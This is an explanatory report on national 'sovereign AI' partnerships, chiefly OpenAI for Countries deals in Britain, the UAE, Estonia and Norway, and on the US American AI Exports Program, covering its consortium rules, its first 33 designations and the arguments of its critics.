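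Reporting suggests that the plan was never far advanced. A Guardian investigation found that OpenAI apparently did not visit a key site before announcing the project (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI never visited its Stargate UK site, Guardian finds*). A fuller account in Chinese, 凤凰网's *英国“星际之门”项目被曝为“空头支票”* (2026), says the newspaper's sources described a rushed request from the British government, which wanted a big announcement for Trump's visit. Official records showed no meeting between the local authorities and either OpenAI or Nscale, though Nscale said its chief commercial officer had been to the area. OpenAI answered the Guardian's questions by repeating its statement from April.

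Ben Spencer, the Conservative shadow science minister, blamed the government, saying Labour had "prioritised courting big tech headlines" over domestic start-ups and the conditions that attract investment, according to The National's *OpenAI puts UK Stargate project on hold over energy costs* (2026). The science department replied that it was still working with OpenAI and other companies to increase British computing capacity.

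Google may take over the capacity OpenAI gave up at an Nscale site in the London area, ITPro reports. Power is a problem for other customers too. Microsoft withdrew in October as the main customer of Nscale's first British data centre because the electricity supply was badly delayed, according to *Microsoft dropper enda en Nscale-kontrakt* (Seglsten, 2026). Britain may still get the buildings and the chips. But the government had presented the project as a source of sovereign computing power, and as far as either side has disclosed, it had no contractual say in whether OpenAI went ahead.

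### Estonia: services without a data centre

Under its agreement with Estonia, OpenAI supplies ChatGPT to the country's secondary schools. Estonia gets no chips, computing site or copy of the model. This type of partnership gives it the least control over the technology, but may be the easiest to leave. If the service became too expensive or unsuitable, schools could switch to another assistant, with some retraining and the loss of whatever they had built around ChatGPT, and Estonia would not be left with an underused data centre. The Emirates, by contrast, have tied a $30 billion building project, investments in the United States and their relations with China to the same group of American suppliers.

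Deals of this kind can also spread without attracting much attention. In autumn 2026 OpenAI signed further agreements in Abu Dhabi on energy, investment and public services (Lee, 2026, *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment*). Each new use in a ministry or an energy company makes an interruption more disruptive, whether or not the data centre is ready.

### Who could switch it off?

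OpenAI justifies calling its projects sovereign mainly by their location. Keeping data in the country helps a hospital or bank whose regulator bars it from sending records abroad, and a localised ChatGPT can serve people in their own language.

But the country still depends on a single supplier, OpenAI, which is as subject to American law as Microsoft and Amazon are. Under the plan for Stargate UK, British ownership of the building would have put the machines under local control, but OpenAI would still have controlled the model.

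At Stargate UAE, several parties could interrupt the service:

- OpenAI could end the contract or restrict an account.
- The US government could use sanctions to forbid American companies to serve a customer, or refuse licences for more chips.
- The Emirates could cut the power or take over the site. They would then have the chips, but not OpenAI's models or its staff.
- Iran could damage the site, and American involvement gives it a reason to try.

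The Emirates would still have AI. Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute has published its own open-weight models, called Falcon, and the country could run those or others on the chips it already had. To do so, it would need engineers who could take over from Oracle and OpenAI, and a legal right to use the machines. A government negotiating a similar deal could ask for both in the contract, along with a tested open-weight replacement for its essential services. These terms would protect it more than a promise that its data will stay in the country.

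Narvik has a different weakness, because Microsoft is renting much of its computing power. Its owners are European, and Nscale has set up a joint venture with the regional energy group Nordkraft to manage the facilities, according to Telecompaper's *Nscale sets up Narvik data centre management JV*. But local ownership does little for a Norwegian ministry that needs computing power Microsoft has rented. American export law can also affect Nscale, which is developing another Norwegian site, at Glomfjord, for ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. If that site supplies ByteDance with more computing power than the November 2026 rule allows, further chips for the site will need a licence.

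### "Democratic AI" in a monarchy

OpenAI described the programme as a way to spread "democratic AI", and gave three examples of what this meant: people's freedom to choose how they use and direct AI, preventing governments from using AI to amass control, and free competition. Its first partner was the United Arab Emirates, a federation of hereditary monarchies that bans political parties. The partnership is especially hard to reconcile with the second example because the country's national security adviser chairs G42, the local company leading the project.

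The defence of selling to the UAE is that it was going to build AI anyway. OpenAI presented its programme as an alternative to authoritarian systems, and the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China. American operators may also be able to notice and refuse abusive uses that a Chinese supplier would allow. This argument is reasonable, but "democratic" then describes the supplier and its alliances. The argument barely addresses what an Emirati citizen can do if a ministry uses the system against them.

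OpenAI said at the launch that respect for democratic processes and human rights was critical to AI safety, and it published principles for localising ChatGPT in February 2026. To enforce such principles against a government, the company has to be able to see how officials use its models and cut off their access. But it also has a commercial reason not to enforce them. Lee reports that funds in the region were discussing a share in a $20 billion to $30 billion financing round for OpenAI. The programme's aims also conflict. If the UAE could run the models without OpenAI, it would have more sovereign AI, but OpenAI would have no practical way to keep that AI democratic.

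## The American AI Exports Program

In July 2025, two months after OpenAI launched OpenAI for Countries, President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to create a programme for the whole American AI industry. Companies would form groups to offer complete packages of AI technology, and US officials would promote the packages abroad. Commerce named it the American AI Exports Program. Since autumn 2026 it has been called the American SI Exports Program, because the administration now calls all AI "Super Intelligence", whether or not it is more capable than humans.

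### The executive order

Executive Order 14320, "Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack", dates from 23 July 2025. Its stated aims are to preserve American leadership in AI and to reduce other countries' dependence on AI from America's adversaries, but they do not include reducing those countries' dependence on the United States. The White House's AI Action Plan, published the same day, justified exporting AI on the grounds that other countries would turn to America's rivals if America failed to meet their demand.

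Under the programme, a "full-stack" package must cover five layers: hardware (including cloud services), data pipelines and labelling, models, security, and applications.

Commerce runs the programme and consults the State, War and Energy departments and the White House science office. The order relies on agencies that already finance American exports and investment, and it created no new fund. The Export-Import Bank can lend to foreign buyers or guarantee their loans, the International Development Finance Corporation can take equity stakes and insure investors against political risk, and the Trade and Development Agency can pay for feasibility studies. An existing interagency body, the Economic Diplomacy Action Group, coordinates this support, as Mondaq's *Department of Commerce Launches American AI Exports Program* explains.

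### How a package gets on the menu

Commerce set out the detailed rules in the International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026), which opened on 1 April 2026. An American cloud company that wants to sell an AI system to public hospitals in Brazil, for example, first has to form a consortium that covers all five layers, even if Brazil later buys only some of them. It doesn't need a buyer yet. Commerce calls this a "pre-set" consortium, and the consortium's package would join a standing menu that American officials can show to foreign governments and companies.

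The cloud company can lead the group because it is based in the United States, has no foreign parent and has experience selling abroad. The American subsidiary of a Japanese company could join but not lead. The largest supplier by value in each layer must also be a member, so Nvidia would have to join if its chips made up the largest share of the hardware layer. A Brazilian firm could install the system and train hospital staff without joining.

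For hardware, Commerce presumes that a package has enough American content if at least 51 percent of its value comes from manufacturing in the United States. That threshold could be hard to meet, since most advanced AI chips come from Taiwan. If a package had $100 million of hardware, including $60 million of chips that counted as wholly Taiwanese, the American share could not exceed 40 percent. Some of the chips' value might still count as American, because the measure includes American inputs. Commerce can also approve a package that falls short.

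The owner of a closed model must be at least 51 percent American-owned and controlled. A foreign open-weight model can qualify if an American company installs, adapts and supports it. Chinese models such as Kimi cannot qualify on any terms. The consortium also may not use members, subcontractors or local partners from China or other "countries of concern".

Commerce makes one exception for a buyer's own industry. It can name a foreign company a "National Champion Enterprise", which may then supply the models or the largest share of the hardware. Commerce reserves this status for exceptional cases, and it applies only in the company's home country. A Brazilian developer's closed model could therefore go into the package for Brazil but not into one for Argentina.

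Commerce planned to check each application for completeness within 14 business days and decide within another 60 days. It does not score or rank proposals, or limit how many it can accept. Officials weigh the security risks, the package's cybersecurity and its contribution to the order's aims, and they designate any eligible proposal they judge to be in the national interest. The hospital package would have a stronger case if Brazil were choosing between American and Chinese suppliers and US officials could influence the choice.

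Designation would then make the package eligible for four kinds of support:

| Support | What the consortium may get | What Commerce does not guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Promotion | A place on the menu and at official events | That anyone will buy the package |
| Advocacy | Introductions to foreign officials and backing for particular bids | That officials will back it in any specific way |
| Export licences | Priority review of applications linked to a sale | That BIS will approve them |
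| Financing | Priority referral to federal agencies | That any agency will lend, invest or insure |

Commerce promises "one or more" of these, and only when officials consider the support in the American interest. On the programme's website, Commerce's *AI Consortia* page advertises "priority access to federal financing", but under the call for proposals this means a referral to an agency that applies its own lending standards. Commerce can also support a rival American bid, including one from outside the programme.

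If the Brazilian government owned the hospital system's data centre, the chips would still need a licence under the November 2026 rule, and designation could only move the application up the queue.

### The first 33 packages

Commerce launched the programme on 21 October 2025, the last day of the order's 90-day deadline (Baker Botts, *U.S. Launches American AI Exports Program*). It spent the following weeks collecting comments from industry and extended the comment period at companies' request. It had received 78 applications by the time they closed on 30 June 2026 (International Trade Administration, *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps*, 2026).

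Under Commerce's timetable, even a complete application filed on the last day should have had an answer by about 19 September. Commerce announced the first 33 designations on 16 November, eight weeks later.

Nineteen companies lead the 33 consortia, and several lead more than one. Free Press Journal's *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs Selected* (2026) names Microsoft, IBM, the cybersecurity company Palo Alto Networks and the data company Snowflake from the published list. Other leaders include Salesforce, which sells customer-management software, and Armada (2026), a San Francisco company that makes modular data centres and calls itself "the Sovereign SI Infrastructure company".

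Salesforce's package shows how broadly companies can interpret "full stack". *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (Stan, 2026) describes its main parts. The package uses Hyperforce, Salesforce's cloud system, which runs on American infrastructure, and Informatica's software manages the data. Customers use the Agentforce platform to work with AI agents, which can carry out tasks for an organisation's staff and use Salesforce's xGen models or other companies' models. The head of Salesforce's government cloud business leads the bid.

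A ministry that bought this package would probably get something closer to a software subscription than a national data centre. It could decide what the agents do and which records they may use, while Salesforce would run most of the underlying technology. This may work well for answering citizens' questions or processing applications, but the ministry would have little protection if Salesforce withdrew, unless the contract let it move its data and agents to another system.

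By early December 2026, no foreign government appears to have announced buying a package. This is weak evidence that the program has failed, since the menu had been available for less than three weeks and large public contracts usually take much longer.

The biggest deals have continued outside the programme. On 23 November, the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026) set out an agreement to authorise exports of up to 300,000 advanced chips through 2028. Up to 100,000 are for QAI, Qatar's national AI company, and up to 200,000, two-thirds of the total, are for data centres in Qatar that American companies operate. Commerce did not mention the export programme in its announcement. By negotiating directly, Qatar got a commitment to authorise chip exports, which designation under the programme cannot guarantee.

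### Can a country be sovereign on American technology?

Some governments want to buy less from America. At a summit on digital sovereignty in Berlin in November 2025, President Emmanuel Macron of France said that Europe wanted to design its own products rather than merely be a customer for American or Chinese ones. After years of controversy over American legal access to the data, France has decided to move its national health data platform, the Health Data Hub, from Microsoft's cloud to a provider outside the reach of American law.

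Michael Kratsios, director of the White House science office, answered such demands for the administration at the AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026. He argued that no country can realistically make the whole AI stack alone, and that real sovereignty means owning and using the best technology to benefit a country's own people. On this view, a country that waits until it has built its own technology loses time and gains little independence. He presented the export programme, including its provision for national champions, as a way to combine American technology with local control.

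The Brookings study supports Kratsios on self-sufficiency, but French officials were worried more narrowly about an American company holding patients' records. They could object to that and still accept foreign technology in general. For them, the choice was between suppliers under different legal systems, and Europe already has cloud companies that can do the work.

American officials also describe the programme differently to their own companies. William Kimmitt, the under secretary of commerce responsible for it, said in an International Trade Administration press release that it would help ensure that global AI infrastructure "is built on American technology, standards, and values". A buyer could own every server in such a system and still have to follow technical standards and security rules it did not help write.

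The provision for national champions partly meets the demand for control. A country with a capable AI company could get American chips and financing while using a domestic model, which it could keep running if its American suppliers left. But Commerce decides which foreign companies qualify, and it must find that their participation advances the American national interest. Countries without a capable AI company, including many of those most dependent on imports, would gain nothing from the provision.

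A more serious problem for Kratsios's argument is that the US government has already interrupted access to American models. In 2026 it used export controls to shut off access to Anthropic's latest models, then restored it 18 days later, according to Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security. A foreign hospital that had built its services on one of these models would have needed a substitute for those 18 days, regardless of its contract with Anthropic.

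The State Department's separate Pax Silica initiative aims to secure AI supply chains, from minerals to chips. It began in December 2025, when a small group of partner countries signed a declaration. *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (Combs, 2026) reported further initiatives in June 2026. In August, the department launched a scheme to speed up trade in AI-related goods with allies, according to *US Aims to Boost Trade of AI-Related Goods With Allies* (PYMNTS, 2026).

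Signing the Pax Silica declaration does not guarantee a country access to chips. Singapore was one of the first signatories, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) still included it in the November licensing rule. In BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the Commerce Department also warned that it might respond to countries that tolerate evasion of the rule by imposing import restrictions or downgrading their status under American export controls.

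### Would companies have made these sales anyway?

Supporters of the programme see it as an answer to Chinese competition. *Recommendations for Promoting American AI Abroad* (2025), from the Washington think tank CNAS, calls it "ambitious and essential" and points out that Huawei and Alibaba already market "AI in a box", a package of chips, cloud services and trained models for less technically sophisticated buyers. A government with few engineers might well prefer one package to separate contracts with a dozen American companies. The America First Policy Institute's *Exporting American AI to Create Jobs, Grow Our Economy, and Beat China* adds that American standards will spread with American products.

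Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, share the aim of competing with China but doubt that the programme will achieve it. They argue that Commerce has left the main strategic choices to industry, with little guidance on which countries matter or what buyers there want, so it may approve deals that companies would have made anyway. They identify a data centre in South Korea as the first project marketed under the programme. South Korea is a rich American ally whose companies could import chips freely even under the AI Diffusion Rule, so it is not where American suppliers most need help.

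They also recognise that this is hard to fix. The deals that most need government support often have the weakest business case, and the countries where China competes hardest are those that most want to avoid choosing between China and the US.

Their main proposed fix is a stricter test for each deal. Officials would ask whether it has a serious buyer in a geopolitical "swing state", whether the buyer has shown real intent, and whether the American company has a good record. Support would depend on customer checks, cybersecurity and measures against chip smuggling. In a few important cases, Commerce and the Trade and Development Agency would turn a foreign partner's needs into a public specification. American companies would compete to meet it, the partner would choose the winner, and federal agencies would help finance the winning bid.

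This last proposal would give buyers considerably more control than the present menu. A government could specify local encryption keys, a model it can run itself or a right to take over the data centre, and see which companies would offer them. Under the pre-set route, companies design the package before they have a buyer.

The November designations mostly support Winter-Levy and Tawil's criticism. Microsoft and IBM have sold to foreign governments for decades, and Salesforce says its technology already supports government work in more than 30 countries. Armada is younger and might benefit more from official introductions, but it was also already winning business before its designation. Days earlier, it and its manufacturing partner Johnson Controls had started continuous production in Dublin, and the first large system, part of an order for five, was going to Norway, according to EconoTimes'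 *Armada and Johnson Controls Start Continuous Data Center Production in Dublin* (2026).

Government advocacy is not new either, since an American AI company could already ask an ambassador to support its bid. In October, before Commerce had designated any package, the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Department of Commerce Shatters Records with $383 Billion in Advocacy Commercial Deals* (2026) credited the department's Advocacy Center with helping American companies win $383 billion of foreign business since January 2025. That total covers all industries, and some of those companies would presumably have won without help.

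There is some evidence on the other side. Commerce designated fewer than half of the 78 proposals in its first group, though it may still accept others. Its call for proposals named no countries, but it favoured markets where American officials could sway a choice between American and Chinese technology. The program also offers priority licence review, which companies can't get from a bank or a sales team. That review became more valuable three days after the designations, when the new licensing rule took effect. In the five countries the rule added, priority review matters most for data centres that local companies or governments own, because American-owned buyers are exempt.

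Supporters and critics of the program both want deals that last, which is a problem for buyers who later want a non-American supplier. *America has a plan to win the AI export race*, an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, argues for moving early because relationships with suppliers deepen and switching costs rise. Winter-Levy and Tawil likewise favour uses that are "sticky" enough to become a foundation for more American AI. They would make American suppliers compete so that buyers depend less on any one company, but a ministry that could easily switch from Microsoft to IBM might still find it expensive to switch to a European or Chinese supplier.

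The programme's second phase will be a better test of whether it leads to new sales. Since 30 November, companies have been able to apply with an "on-demand" consortium, formed for a specific foreign deal and covering only the layers required. Commerce can ask who the buyer is, which competitors the buyer is considering and why the sale needs government help. A country that already has a data centre and a domestic model could use this route to buy just its chips or security software from American companies and keep control of the rest.
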